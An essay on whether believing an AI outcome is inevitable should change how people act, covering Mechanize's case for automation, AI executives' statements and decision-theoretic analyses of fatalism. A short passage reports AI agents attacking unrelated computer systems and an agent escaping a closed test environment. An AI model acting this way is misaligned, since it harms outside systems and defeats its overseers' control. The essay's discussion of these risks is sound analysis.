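# Should believing an AI outcome is inevitable change how one acts to shape it?

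## The claim that an AI outcome is inevitable

An inevitability claim about artificial intelligence is a statement that a particular outcome, such as superintelligence or the automation of all work, will happen and that nobody can prevent it. Company founders, senators and critics of technology have all made such claims, and most of them go on to advise building the technology first, keeping away from it or preparing for it. Whether this advice follows depends partly on AI and partly on a much older question, debated by ancient philosophers, of whether there is any point in acting if the future is settled. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and game theory, which deals with several decision-makers at once, have since made that question more precise.

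### The Mechanize argument

The bluntest recent version comes from three people at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, and the barriers will slow it, but the water gets to the valley floor regardless. Their argument has five steps:

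1. People discover technologies more than they design them. Each technology rests on earlier ones, so societies arrive at roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order.
2. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and nothing else does the job nearly as well, efforts to prevent it fail.
3. AI that fully replaces human workers is a technology of this kind.
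4. Full automation is desirable, because its benefits will probably far exceed its costs.
5. So people should hasten it.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims, which evidence could support or refute. Step 4 is evaluative, but it also involves a forecast, since one has to guess what full automation would bring before judging it. Step 5 is a practical claim about what people should do.

Barnett and colleagues support the first two steps with historical cases, from the telephone to nuclear weapons. They support the third with an economic argument, using room-cleaning as the example. A vacuum cleaner makes a human cleaner faster, but every room still needs a human in it. A thousand robots that do the whole job can clean a thousand rooms without human cleaners. They expect machines to replace workers in virtually every job this way, though they grant that AI will mostly assist workers in the short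 run. They also expect any country that declines to adopt AI to fall far behind the rest. They argue that this outcome is desirable because it would bring material abundance, medical cures that lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain.

Barnett and colleagues' argument depends less on inevitability than their title suggests. They accept that bans and regulation can delay a technology, and their advice to hasten automation makes sense only if people can also bring it forward. So even on their account the timing is open, and their case for sooner rather than later rests on the claim that automation is good. If automation were terrible instead of desirable, the same three factual steps would support delaying it for as long as possible. They seem to recognise this, because they answer a reader who accepts the inevitability but still wants delay by listing automation's benefits.

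The inevitability claim rules out an option many people would prefer, AI that helps workers without replacing them. Barnett and colleagues call the choice between helping workers and replacing them a false one. Someone who wants AI only to help workers therefore has to contest the factual steps in the argument for inevitability, while someone who just wants more time does not.

### The outcomes at issue, and how near they are

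Full automation is one of four outcomes that come up in these arguments, and it is easy to run them together.

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human.
- **Superintelligence** is AI far beyond human ability in practically every field; the comparison in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is with the distance between people and fieldmice.
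- **Full automation** is the state of affairs in which machines do virtually every job that people now do for pay.
- **Loss of human control** means that people can no longer correct, redirect or switch off the AI systems that matter.

A person can consistently believe that one of these outcomes is inevitable without believing that the others are. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". A few paragraphs later, he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

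Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, has taken a similar position more recently. In 2019 he told *The New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible", a remark that the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes in his newsletter Obsolete as a Silicon Valley creed. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Their willingness never to build it fits poorly with a belief that it will happen anyway. Still, a preference is weak evidence about what is possible, and the two men did not say who would check that companies keep to a limit.

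By December 2026, AI has advanced far enough that the subject is no longer remote. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, describes as widely considered the hardest unsolved problem in mathematics. Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, wrote that he had guided the company's model Claude through the proof. AI also does a growing part of the work of building better AI, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributes a drastic acceleration since about the summer to this loop. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may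 close*, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway burst of such improvement.

Full automation and any lasting loss of control are still forecasts, but smaller failures of control have already happened. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacking computer systems unrelated to their task. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The pause is awkward for both sides of the debate, because a leading company did stop for a while but says that doing so hurt its competitive position.

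### One belief, opposite advice

People who think advanced AI is inevitable agree on little else. They give four kinds of advice, each with an identifiable proponent.

One response to believing that powerful AI is inevitable is to build it before someone worse does. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that its creation was probably inevitable once humanity invented the transistor. He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He concluded that democracies should stay ahead, deny their rivals advanced chips for a few years, and use the lead to build more carefully. His recommendation differs from Mechanize's, which is simply to go faster.

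Amodei's position has since changed. In January he called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable", though he allowed for a slight moderation. By September he was calling on the industry to slow down. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still held that stopping or pausing is infeasible and undesirable, but he wanted AI developers to slow down enough to get through the dangerous period safely. He says the acceleration and the OpenAI incident changed his mind, but these are both about danger, and neither is directly about whether slowing is feasible. Alarm may make coordination easier, in which case his change of position is reasonable. But that would mean a slowdown had been infeasible only because not enough people wanted it yet.

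A second response is to take no part. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, in an essay for The Free Press, described a feeling that "something vast and unstoppable" had shifted in the 2020s, and he identified it as the birth of artificial intelligence. Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?*, a review of his 2025 book, quotes his call to "create our own cultures of refusal". The point of such refusal is how one lives, so it can be worth doing even if it doesn't slow anything down.

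Some people argue for preparation. Senator Richard Blumenthal took roughly this position in the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), he treated a pause as unfeasible even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, which leaves legislators to manage its arrival. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give similar advice from a weaker premise. They think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI up and nobody agrees to slow down. Because their forecast is conditional, they can recommend preparation without claiming that the outcome is inevitable.

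Signed statements of pure surrender are harder to find, perhaps because people who have given up are less likely to write essays. The nearest case is Elon Musk's, which is optimistic. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports his view that AI will create such abundance that retirement savings "won't matter". Musk tells people to give up ordinary prudence because he expects a good outcome. The economics columnist Allison Schrager, who calls herself an AI optimist, replied on 27 January 2026 in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, objecting that AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics.

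The belief that an AI outcome is inevitable can lead people to race, refuse, prepare or not bother saving, so it does not by itself settle how to act. Barnett and Amodei disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Kingsnorth disagrees with both about whether the world it produces is desirable. Musk's advice not to bother saving also assumes that the benefits will reach people who did nothing to secure them.

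Critics mostly dispute the belief itself. Luke Drago, co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, answered Mechanize within the month in *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025). He named the view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before anyone's birth who is saved and who is damned, and he charged that the view lets people disown responsibility for what they choose to speed up. He disputes nearly every step of Mechanize's argument. He argues that people invent technologies and can steer the order in which they arrive, and that AI that keeps humans at work may turn out to be competitive. He also thinks full automation puts far more at risk than Barnett and colleagues allow.

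The essay *On Inevitability* (August 2026) also disputes the inference. It argues that even if superintelligence is certain to come eventually, that is no reason to build it today, just as the certainty of death is no reason to die today. This seems plainly right, and it undermines any argument that goes from "eventually" to "now" without a further premise. Barnett and colleagues supply such a premise, that full automation is good, so the objection applies to them only if that premise fails.

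Alexandr Wang is a surprising critic of this claim because he is the chief AI officer of Meta, which is trying to build superintelligence. On 22 November 2026, he called the industry's habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable a form of "lazy thinking", Giella reported. AI companies have a motive for this habit. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that Altman and Amodei published in the autumn of 2024 and finds that both men present AGI as historically inevitable and their own companies as indispensable to a good result. This motive doesn't make the claim false, but it does mean that frequent repetition by the people building the technology is weak evidence for it.

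### Acts, states and expected value

Separating good advice from bad requires a few terms from decision theory. An *act* is something a person or organisation can choose to do. A *state* is a way the world might be that affects the result but that the chooser does not pick. An *outcome* is what an act leads to in a given state. A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The *expected value* of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the credence in the state that produces it.

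Take a town whose main employer is a call centre. The council thinks it 80 per cent likely that AI will take over the work within ten years, so its credence is 0.8. It can set up a retraining fund or do nothing. Suppose that the fund costs 10 units, that losing the call centre does 100 units of harm to an unprepared town, and that the fund would cut the harm to 40. The four possible outcomes then have these values:

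| Act | AI takes over the work | AI does not take over the work |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the fund | −50 | −10 |
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 |

The expected value of the fund is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−10) = −42. The expected value of doing nothing is 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 0 = −80. The fund has the smaller expected loss, so the council should set it up.

Now suppose the council becomes convinced that the takeover is inevitable, so its credence rises to 1. The fund then has a value of −50 and doing nothing has a value of −100. The fund's advantage grows from 38 units to 50, so certainty strengthens the case for acting. If its credence were below one in six, the council would do better to keep its money.

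The automation of the call centre is an "AI outcome" in ordinary talk, but in the table it is a state because a town council has no say in whether it happens. The sum uses a probability of 0.8 in both rows for the same reason. A frontier AI company or a national government can't assume that the probability is the same whatever it does, since its own act may change it. Claiming that the outcome is inevitable means claiming that the act won't change the probability.

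The first step in testing the claim is to word it exactly, because adding "someday", "by 2035" or "unless governments cooperate" to the same sentence produces three different predictions. The next questions are whether inevitability would make action pointless even if it were real, and whether people who urge others to bring about the inevitable undercut their own case. The factual premises can then be checked against the record of earlier technologies that people thought nobody could stop. After that, one can ask how much difference one participant makes and how rivals who hold the same belief behave. A sensible choice between hastening an outcome, abstaining from it and steering it requires answers to all of these questions.

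## Stating exactly what is said to be inevitable

Two people can both believe that superintelligence is inevitable and still disagree about whether it will arrive in their lifetimes, who will build it and whether a treaty could stop it. The slogan is too vague to test. Answering five questions makes it precise:

1. Which outcome does the speaker mean?
2. In what form will it come?
3. By when?
4. Given what? The speaker usually assumes something, for example that research continues or that governments fail to cooperate.
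5. Who is unable to prevent it: one engineer, one company, one country, or everybody acting together?

### The outcome and its details

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave an early description of the outcome, which Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition covers only what the machine can do, not who owns it, how many there are or whether anyone uses it. Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that people can obtain a capability without using it in any particular way, or at all.

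Scholars of technology have argued for decades about how much of its development is fixed. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the dispute to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2025. Social constructivists study the decisions of particular inventors and firms. They find dead ends and competing visions, and no reason why the bicycle had to look the way it does. Scholars who study whole centuries find regularities, such as how hard it is to imagine nuclear power coming before coal power. Dafoe thinks both camps can be right because they work at different scales. He compares them to people studying water, where wind and thrown stones explain the ripples and the moon explains the tides.

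On this picture, the arrival of machines that outthink people might be inevitable, while which company builds them and what method it uses might be details that people can still change. But somebody has to decide which features count as details. The Russian Marxist Georgii Plekhanov held that individuals can change only the timing of historical outcomes and their less significant features. Dray (1967), in *Determinism in History*, calls this an "uneasy compromise" and thinks that such divisions often look arbitrary. With AI, for example, if the inevitable outcome is simply that a superintelligence exists, then whether people can switch it off is a detail, yet most people would care more about that detail than about the outcome. Timing could also matter enormously if safety research needs another ten years. So even if the broad outcome is fixed, what remains open may matter a great deal.

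A vaguer outcome is also easier to call inevitable. "Computers will become more capable" is a very safe prediction, but evidence for it gives little support to a much riskier prediction, such as "An American company will build a superintelligence that nobody controls."

### Four kinds of inevitability

Let O be the outcome, *a* an act, and P(O | *a*) the probability that O happens if someone does *a*. The main kinds of inevitability are as follows.

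- *Individual unavoidability*: P(O | *a*) = 1 for every act *a* open to one person or organisation, with everyone else carrying on as expected.
- *Unconditional inevitability*: P(O | *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ) = 1 for every combination of acts open to everybody, where *a*₁ is the first person's act, *a*₂ the second person's, and so on.
- *Conditional inevitability*: P(O | C) = 1 for some stated condition C. This gives no probability for C itself, and none for O if C fails.
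- *Dated inevitability*: P(O by year *t*) = 1. This gives a deadline, and the speaker still has to add who is unable to prevent the outcome.

A sensible speaker who calls an outcome inevitable means that its probability is close to 1, such as 0.99, rather than exactly 1, since nobody can rule out an event such as an asteroid strike. The definitions work just as well with 0.99 as with 1.

The words "for every act" matter more than the number. Someone can be 99 per cent sure that a bakery will open tomorrow because the baker wants to open it, even though the baker could easily stay in bed. P(opens) is 0.99, but P(opens | baker stays in bed) is close to 0. Many confident forecasts of superintelligence are similarly based on the fact that rich and able people are trying to build it. That is a good reason to expect superintelligence, but it is no evidence that those people couldn't stop.

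Almost nothing that people make is inevitable in the literal, unconditional sense. Dray observes that a revolution could hardly occur if nobody revolted. *On Inevitability* contrasts human action with the sunrise and the orbits of the planets, which it treats as truly inevitable. If everybody refused to build a superintelligence, there wouldn't be one. People who call an AI outcome inevitable presumably know this, so they must mean something weaker.

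### What historians can mean by the word

Beardsley (1971), in *Inevitability in History*, tried to work out what the weaker thing is. He used the claim that the Tet offensive, a surprise attack on South Vietnamese cities in early 1968, made it inevitable that the United States would begin to withdraw its troops. A historian who says this cannot mean that nothing could have kept the troops there, because an accident with nerve gas might have made the United States uninhabitable and left the soldiers better off staying. The historian also cannot mean that the withdrawal would have begun no matter what anyone did, since someone had to want it and give the orders.

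Beardsley proposes that the offensive made withdrawal inevitable if, after the offensive and because of it, nothing that opponents of withdrawal had the power to do, alone or together, would have prevented the withdrawal. He counts an action as within someone's power if they would have performed it had they tried. The words "because of it" exclude coincidences. A strike by rubbish collectors in Philadelphia at the same time would not have made the withdrawal inevitable, even if opposition was hopeless from then on.

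This analysis takes it as given that some people want the outcome and asks only what their opponents could do. It suits AI well. On this reading, "superintelligence is inevitable" means that those who oppose it cannot stop those who want it. This is far more plausible than the literal reading, but it does not excuse the builders. The head of an AI company could truthfully say that critics were powerless to stop the company, but it would not follow that the company had no choice.

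Amodei's remark that powerful AI was probably inevitable once humanity had the transistor fits Beardsley's pattern, in which an earlier event supposedly settled a later one. Read this way, the claim is very strong, because it means that nothing opponents could have done, separately or together, over about eight decades would have prevented powerful AI. Beardsley notes that one well-established example of an action that would have worked is enough to refute such a claim. But it is hard to establish what would have happened if people had acted differently, so these claims are hard to refute as well as to prove. Historians at least know that the event they are explaining took place, whereas a person who calls superintelligence inevitable has to forecast it and also show that nobody can prevent it.

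Beardsley adds that every event is inevitable by the last moment before it happens, so calling an event "inevitable" is trivial unless it became so well before then. Someone who calls an AI outcome inevitable should therefore say when it became, or will become, too late to prevent. Opponents are decades too late if that point was the invention of the transistor, but they may still have time if it comes when AI systems can improve themselves without human help.

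Whether an outcome is inevitable also depends on which preventive measures count. People who say that a candidate's blunders made the other side's victory inevitable are thinking of votes and ignoring assassination. Beardsley suspects that speakers often have only legal actions in mind, and he warns that this habit can make history look more inevitable than it is. People seem to leave out options in a similar way when they talk about AI. A worldwide halt to making advanced chips would presumably slow AI a great deal. Someone who ignores that option because it would be ruinously expensive is claiming that prevention costs too much, which may be correct but needs an argument about costs.

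Beardsley thinks that anyone who says one event made another inevitable is committed to a general rule that, under certain conditions, events like the first must lead to events like the second. Historians can support such a rule with evidence from parallel cases and from what they know about human motives, for example that proud politicians avoid a fight they will probably lose.

A trend is weaker evidence than a rule of this kind. Dray reports the philosopher Karl Popper's complaint that believers in historical inevitability confuse trends with laws. A law specifies what will happen if certain conditions hold, whereas a trend only describes what has happened so far. Astronomers can predict eclipses because laws of motion explain the paths of the planets and hardly anything from outside disturbs the solar system.

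Dafoe's examples of trends that seem to continue whatever anyone decides include Moore's law and the scaling laws of AI. Moore's law describes the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which is a trend by Popper's standard. A scaling law is closer to a real law because it relates the computing that goes into a model to how well the model performs, but it doesn't imply that anyone will pay for the computing.

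### From "nobody alone" to "nobody"

Suppose a council of nine votes unanimously to close a library, and a simple majority is enough. If any one member had voted no, the result would have been eight to one and the library would still have closed. So each member can truthfully say, "I couldn't have prevented it." Yet if five members had voted no, the library would have stayed open. In the notation above, P(O | *a*) = 1 for either vote a single member could cast, while P(O | five vote no) = 0.

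It therefore does not follow from "each person is unable to stop it" that "people together are unable to stop it." The mistake is easy to make because "no one can stop it" can mean either.

It is useful to know how small a group could stop the outcome. For the library it is five, since four votes against would still lose. For AI, *On Inevitability* gives several reasons to think the group is small. It counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city. Each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars, and the few specialists who can make these advances keep moving between the same employers. It also treats America and China as the only countries in the race. The count of two companies seems too low, since Google DeepMind also builds frontier models, but even ten organisations would be few enough to negotiate with one another.

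But others might take their place. Beardsley discusses a division of soldiers who refuse to advance. If enough other soldiers want to attack, the army will find or raise another division, so the advance is inevitable even though no particular soldier's part in it is inevitable. He thinks some group actions in history are inevitable in roughly this way and many are not. If AI companies are replaceable like this, the group that could stop superintelligence has to include their potential replacements or someone with power over them, such as a government that controls the chip supply.

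It would be just as wrong to assume that a group will act because it can. Nine councillors can settle the matter in an afternoon, while rival governments may each fear that the other will cheat. But someone who says a halt is impossible because the US and Chinese governments will never agree to one is predicting what those governments will do, and they could prove the prediction wrong by agreeing.

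### "Eventually" and "within ten years"

Without a date, "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, and in that time almost anything will happen, including human extinction. A speaker can then defend a claim of inevitability by saying the outcome will happen at some point in the next million years, yet use the claim to decide what to do this year. To prevent this, *On Inevitability* replaces "inevitable" with "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years. If AGI is 5-inevitable, it is certain to exist within five years.

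The date matters a great deal. Suppose an outcome has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year in which it has not already happened. The chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, so it is far from 10-inevitable. Within 500 years the chance is about 99 per cent, which makes it very nearly 500-inevitable.

Now suppose that regulation halves the yearly chance. The 500-year figure falls only to about 92 per cent, so someone who thinks only about "eventually" will conclude that regulation hardly matters. But the average wait has doubled, from 100 years to 200. (These numbers are only for illustration, and many people expect superintelligence far sooner.)

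Adding a date to a forecast doesn't justify the inference from "eventually" to "now", because the forecast still doesn't settle what people should do. Even if superintelligence were inevitable within ten years, it could arrive in year three or year ten, and people might have good reasons to prefer year ten.

*On Inevitability* denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable, mainly because the industry is so centralised. A few companies have adopted the same methods at about the same time, and the essay holds that they have little political power to resist regulation. The claim about political power seems doubtful, since these companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The point about centralisation is better, because anyone who wants to stop a few enormous projects knows where to find them.

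Dafoe's comments to 80,000 Hours suggest a reply. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent, adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors, long before computing was cheap enough for the method to have much impact. Once computing is very cheap, any PhD student can experiment, so a breakthrough that one person misses will probably occur to someone else. Dafoe concludes that a given breakthrough will almost certainly come within some window of time.

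If he is right, centralisation is a good argument against the claim that superintelligence is inevitable within a few years, but a poor one against the claim that it is inevitable within several decades. Perhaps only a handful of organisations could build one within five years, while thousands might be able to within fifty. The longer-term claim is therefore easier to defend, but less relevant to what anyone should do this year. It also depends on cheap computing, which governments could affect by restricting chips.

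### Inevitable given what?

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, the best-known general argument that advanced technology is bound to come, is conditional. It says that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that neglecting a technology only delays it, because someone may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a broader version that covers every technological capability the laws of physics allow.

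Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people try, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other science continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence that left the rest of science alone would be an example of the second, so anyone who thinks such a ban is possible has to reject the conjecture. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect research to stop before it is complete.

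The conjecture gives no dates, and Bostrom says that its results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws around them and the choices people make. It also applies to unthreatening technologies. If reliable methods for controlling a superintelligence are possible and count as an important basic capability, the conjecture implies that people will eventually obtain them too. It leaves open whether those methods would arrive before superintelligence, which could matter more than anything else.

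Bostrom (2009), in a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, asks people who doubt that radical technologies will ever come whether they doubt that these are feasible at all, or only that they will arrive soon. People who believe in inevitability could fairly be asked the same question. The essay also describes a situation in which progress might stop. In the past, if one country adopted policies that ended its growth, others kept growing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, would have no outside competitor to do this. A singleton might also make bad policies permanent, so the possibility of stopping progress is hardly a reason to want one. But that possibility does suggest that much of the apparent inevitability of technology comes from competition.

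Dafoe made competition the centre of his academic work on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. He told 80,000 Hours that technology merely opens a door and "military–economic competition" pushes people through it. Most groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group uses it to gain an advantage in trade or war. The others then have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

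This mechanism works only if the technology gives its users a real competitive advantage, at least one group adopts it, and that group can put pressure on the rest. The pressure also needs time to work, which is why determinism looks more convincing over centuries than over a few years.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, its rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop making guns, and Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. Being an island protected it. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, and after some 15 years of upheaval Japan set out to modernise.

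Competition eventually brought guns back to Japan, which supports Dafoe, but it took 200 years. In the terms of Borretti's *On Inevitability*, their return was not even 100-inevitable in 1650.

Dafoe grants that military competition is much weaker today than for most of history, though he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments. He also says that a globally coordinated humanity could deploy AI only where and to the extent that it was safe. So his account supports the claim that powerful AI is inevitable if rivalry is unrestrained. Whether rivalry will stay unrestrained is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on the rivals.

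Critics of the AI industry object that talking about AGI as inevitable takes away people's power to imagine something else. Dafoe answers that a naive picture of what is possible doesn't help people who want to shape history, because they will waste their effort where the system resists change. This seems right, but it is also a reason to state the conditions under which an outcome is inevitable. Campaigners who hear that superintelligence is inevitable unless America and China agree to hold back know to work on an agreement, while those who hear only that it is inevitable learn nothing about where to put their effort.

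### One slogan, five claims

Each row of the table answers the five questions differently for the slogan "superintelligence is inevitable".

| Kind of inevitability | Precise version | What it leaves open to choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Someone will build a superintelligence one day, whatever people do, even if they all act together. | When it comes, what form it takes and what people use it for |
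| Conditional on research | If scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually be able to build a superintelligence. | Whether to continue research, which technologies to develop first, and whether to use the capability |
| Conditional on rivalry | If America and China make no agreement to hold back, one of them will build a superintelligence. | Whether to make an agreement, and what it should cover |
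| Individual | No single company or government can prevent superintelligence by stopping on its own. | Whether to act jointly with others, and whether and how to take part |
| Dated | Someone will build a superintelligence by the end of 2036, whatever its opponents do. | Whether its builders go ahead, how soon before the deadline it comes, and how to prepare |

Taken literally, the unconditional version is false, since everybody could refuse. The individual version is the easiest to believe, at least for companies, because several are working on the same thing. It is less obvious for the American government, which has authority over some of the leading companies. The version about research is plausible, but "eventually" could mean centuries. The version about rivalry is a stronger claim than it looks, because it is true only if at least one of the two countries would go ahead even after coming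 to think superintelligence disastrous for itself. Mechanize's claim about full automation is closest to this version, because it relies on the advantage adopters would gain over everyone else.

A government deciding what to do this year would most like to know whether the dated version is true, but that version is also the hardest to support. It requires a forecast of technical progress and a reason to think that opponents could not delay a few very expensive projects past 2036. Someone who argues for the more modest version about research and then gives advice that depends on the dated one is relying on a much bolder claim than the one they argued for.

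## Testing whether inevitability makes action pointless

Even if someone established the boldest version of the claim, that superintelligence is certain to exist by the end of 2036, it would not follow that there is no point in doing anything about it. Plenty of people would draw that conclusion, and the inference behind it is more than two thousand years old. Philosophers still disagree about exactly what is wrong with it, and it is easy to confuse with a more modest inference that is good.

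### The idle argument

Aristotle noticed that if everything happened of necessity, nobody would need to deliberate or take trouble over anything. Later philosophers turned the thought into what they called the idle argument, about a sick person wondering whether to call a doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. If fate has settled that you will get better, you will get better whether or not you call a doctor.
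2. If fate has settled that you will not get better, you will not get better whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has settled one or the other.
4. So calling a doctor is futile.

In the AI version of the argument, superintelligence either is coming or isn't. If it is, campaigning against it will fail, and if it isn't, campaigning is unnecessary, so there is no point in campaigning. One reason to doubt this argument is that it applies equally to building superintelligence, yet no AI company seems to have shut down because of it. If superintelligence is coming, it will come without these companies' help, and if it isn't, they are wasting their money.

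The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, gave the standard reply in the third century BCE. Perhaps you are fated to call the doctor and to recover because of it. Your recovery is then certain, but it still depends on the call. Likewise, superintelligence might be certain to come because thousands of engineers are certain to build it. Anyone who, like Plekhanov, believes in inevitability but still wants followers to act needs a reply of this kind.

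The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Chrysippus's reply "seems exactly right", but adds two cautions. First, the reply shows only that this argument fails, so fatalism might still be a problem for deliberation in some other way. Second, some versions of the argument don't rely on fate. They start from the premise that you will either get better or not, which is hard to deny. If those versions worked, they would show that effort is futile even for people who don't believe in fate. Chrysippus's reply suggests that they don't work, but it doesn't identify the faulty step.

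### Looking for the faulty step

The version that modern philosophers discuss comes from Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964), which says the argument was very popular in London during the bombing in the Second World War. When the siren sounds and you set off for the shelter, a fatalist tells you that either a bomb will kill you or it won't. If it will, your precautions won't work, and if it won't, you don't need them. Londoners even applied this to individual bombs, saying that each one either had your number on it or didn't.

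Dummett thinks it doesn't help much to answer the fatalist by denying that statements about the future are already true or false, because the fatalist can start again from the claim that "You will die in this raid" will become either true or false. He instead examines the word "if". From "You will survive", the fatalist infers "If you take no precautions, you will survive." Dummett accepts this only on a very weak reading of "if", on which the sentence is true simply because you do survive. On that reading, "If you take no precautions, you will die" can also be true. Both sentences are true when you do take precautions, because the condition they share is then false. So the fatalist's sentence is no evidence that the precautions were unnecessary.

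Stalnaker (1975), in *Indicative Conditionals*, thought this was roughly correct but that it didn't explain why anybody found the argument convincing. On his account, each half of the argument is fine by itself. If you were in a position to accept that you would die in the raid, and hadn't yet decided whether to take shelter, you could reasonably conclude that sheltering was pointless. The same goes for accepting that you would survive. The fatalist's mistake is to combine the two halves. That would be safe if each conclusion followed validly, meaning that it has to be true if its premise is true. But each conclusion is only reasonable, meaning that someone who already accepted the premise would be entitled to accept it. You accept neither premise, because you have no idea whether you will survive.

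In *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, Bledin also places the error in the argument's last step, using a version about what you are "better off" doing. If you are going to die, you are better off finishing your supper than dying after an interrupted one. If you are going to live, you are better off finishing your supper too. So whether or not you are going to die, you are better off staying where you are. Bledin is willing to grant all of this, but he rejects dropping the "whether or not" and concluding simply that you are better off staying where you are.

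His best evidence is a puzzle about cats. Grandma Rose has two orange cats and a grey one, and Grandma Pearl has two grey cats and an orange one. One of the six has gone missing, and each is equally likely to be the missing one. Since there are three cats of each colour, the missing cat is as likely to be orange as grey. But someone could argue that if Rose lost a cat, it was probably orange, and if Pearl lost a cat, it was probably grey, so the two colours aren't equally likely in either case, and therefore aren't equally likely at all. This argument fails because a judgement of likelihood depends on what you know, and each half of the argument assumes you know whose cat is missing, which you don't. Judgements about what you are better off doing depend on your information in the same way.

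This diagnosis applies directly to AI. A legislator who says "suppose superintelligence is coming whatever we do; then a ban is pointless" has reasoned well, but the conclusion holds only under that supposition. To rely on it when voting, the legislator has to know, or at least find it very likely, that superintelligence is coming whatever legislators do.

### States that depend on the act

The fatalist is using dominance reasoning, which means choosing an act because it is better in every possible state of the world. In the air raid example, we can assign a value of -1,000 to death and -1 to the bother of going to the shelter.

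| Act | You die in the raid | You survive the raid |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelter | −1,001 | −1 |
| Stay out | −1,000 | 0 |

Staying out is better by one unit in both columns, but going to the shelter is still the far better choice if the risk of death is 10 per cent outside and 2 per cent in the shelter. The expected loss is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 outside and 0.02 × 1,000 + 1 = 21 in the shelter. Going would be worth the bother if it cut the risk by anything more than one in a thousand.

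Dominance reasoning fails here because it requires act-state independence, the condition that the states don't depend on the act. Whether you die or survive does depend on whether you take shelter. The fatalist's table obscures this because its column headings are "die" and "survive", as though taking shelter didn't change the chance of either.

The repair is to choose states that your act has no effect on, such as where the bombs fall and how big they are.

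| Act | A bomb that kills even in the shelter (2%) | A bomb that kills only people outside (8%) | No dangerous bomb (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelter | −1,001 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay out | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

The expected losses are still 21 and 100, but now neither act dominates the other. Taking shelter does better only in the middle column, which the fatalist's table did not have. Bledin does a similar calculation with a large bomb, a small bomb and no bomb, each with a probability of one third. If life is worth 100 units, death is worth −100 and sheltering subtracts 1, taking shelter has an expected value of about 32, and not taking shelter about −33.

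The same mistake appears in examples other than the air raid. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she would have had more fun not studying. Charlow (2022), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, describes a smoker who would rather smoke whether or not he gets cancer. This reasoning fails for anyone who thinks that studying improves the chance of passing and that smoking raises the risk of cancer.

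Charlow also points out that the air-raid argument has a weak premise. Someone who takes shelter and survives will usually think the shelter may have saved them, so it is odd to say that, given survival, the precautions had no point.

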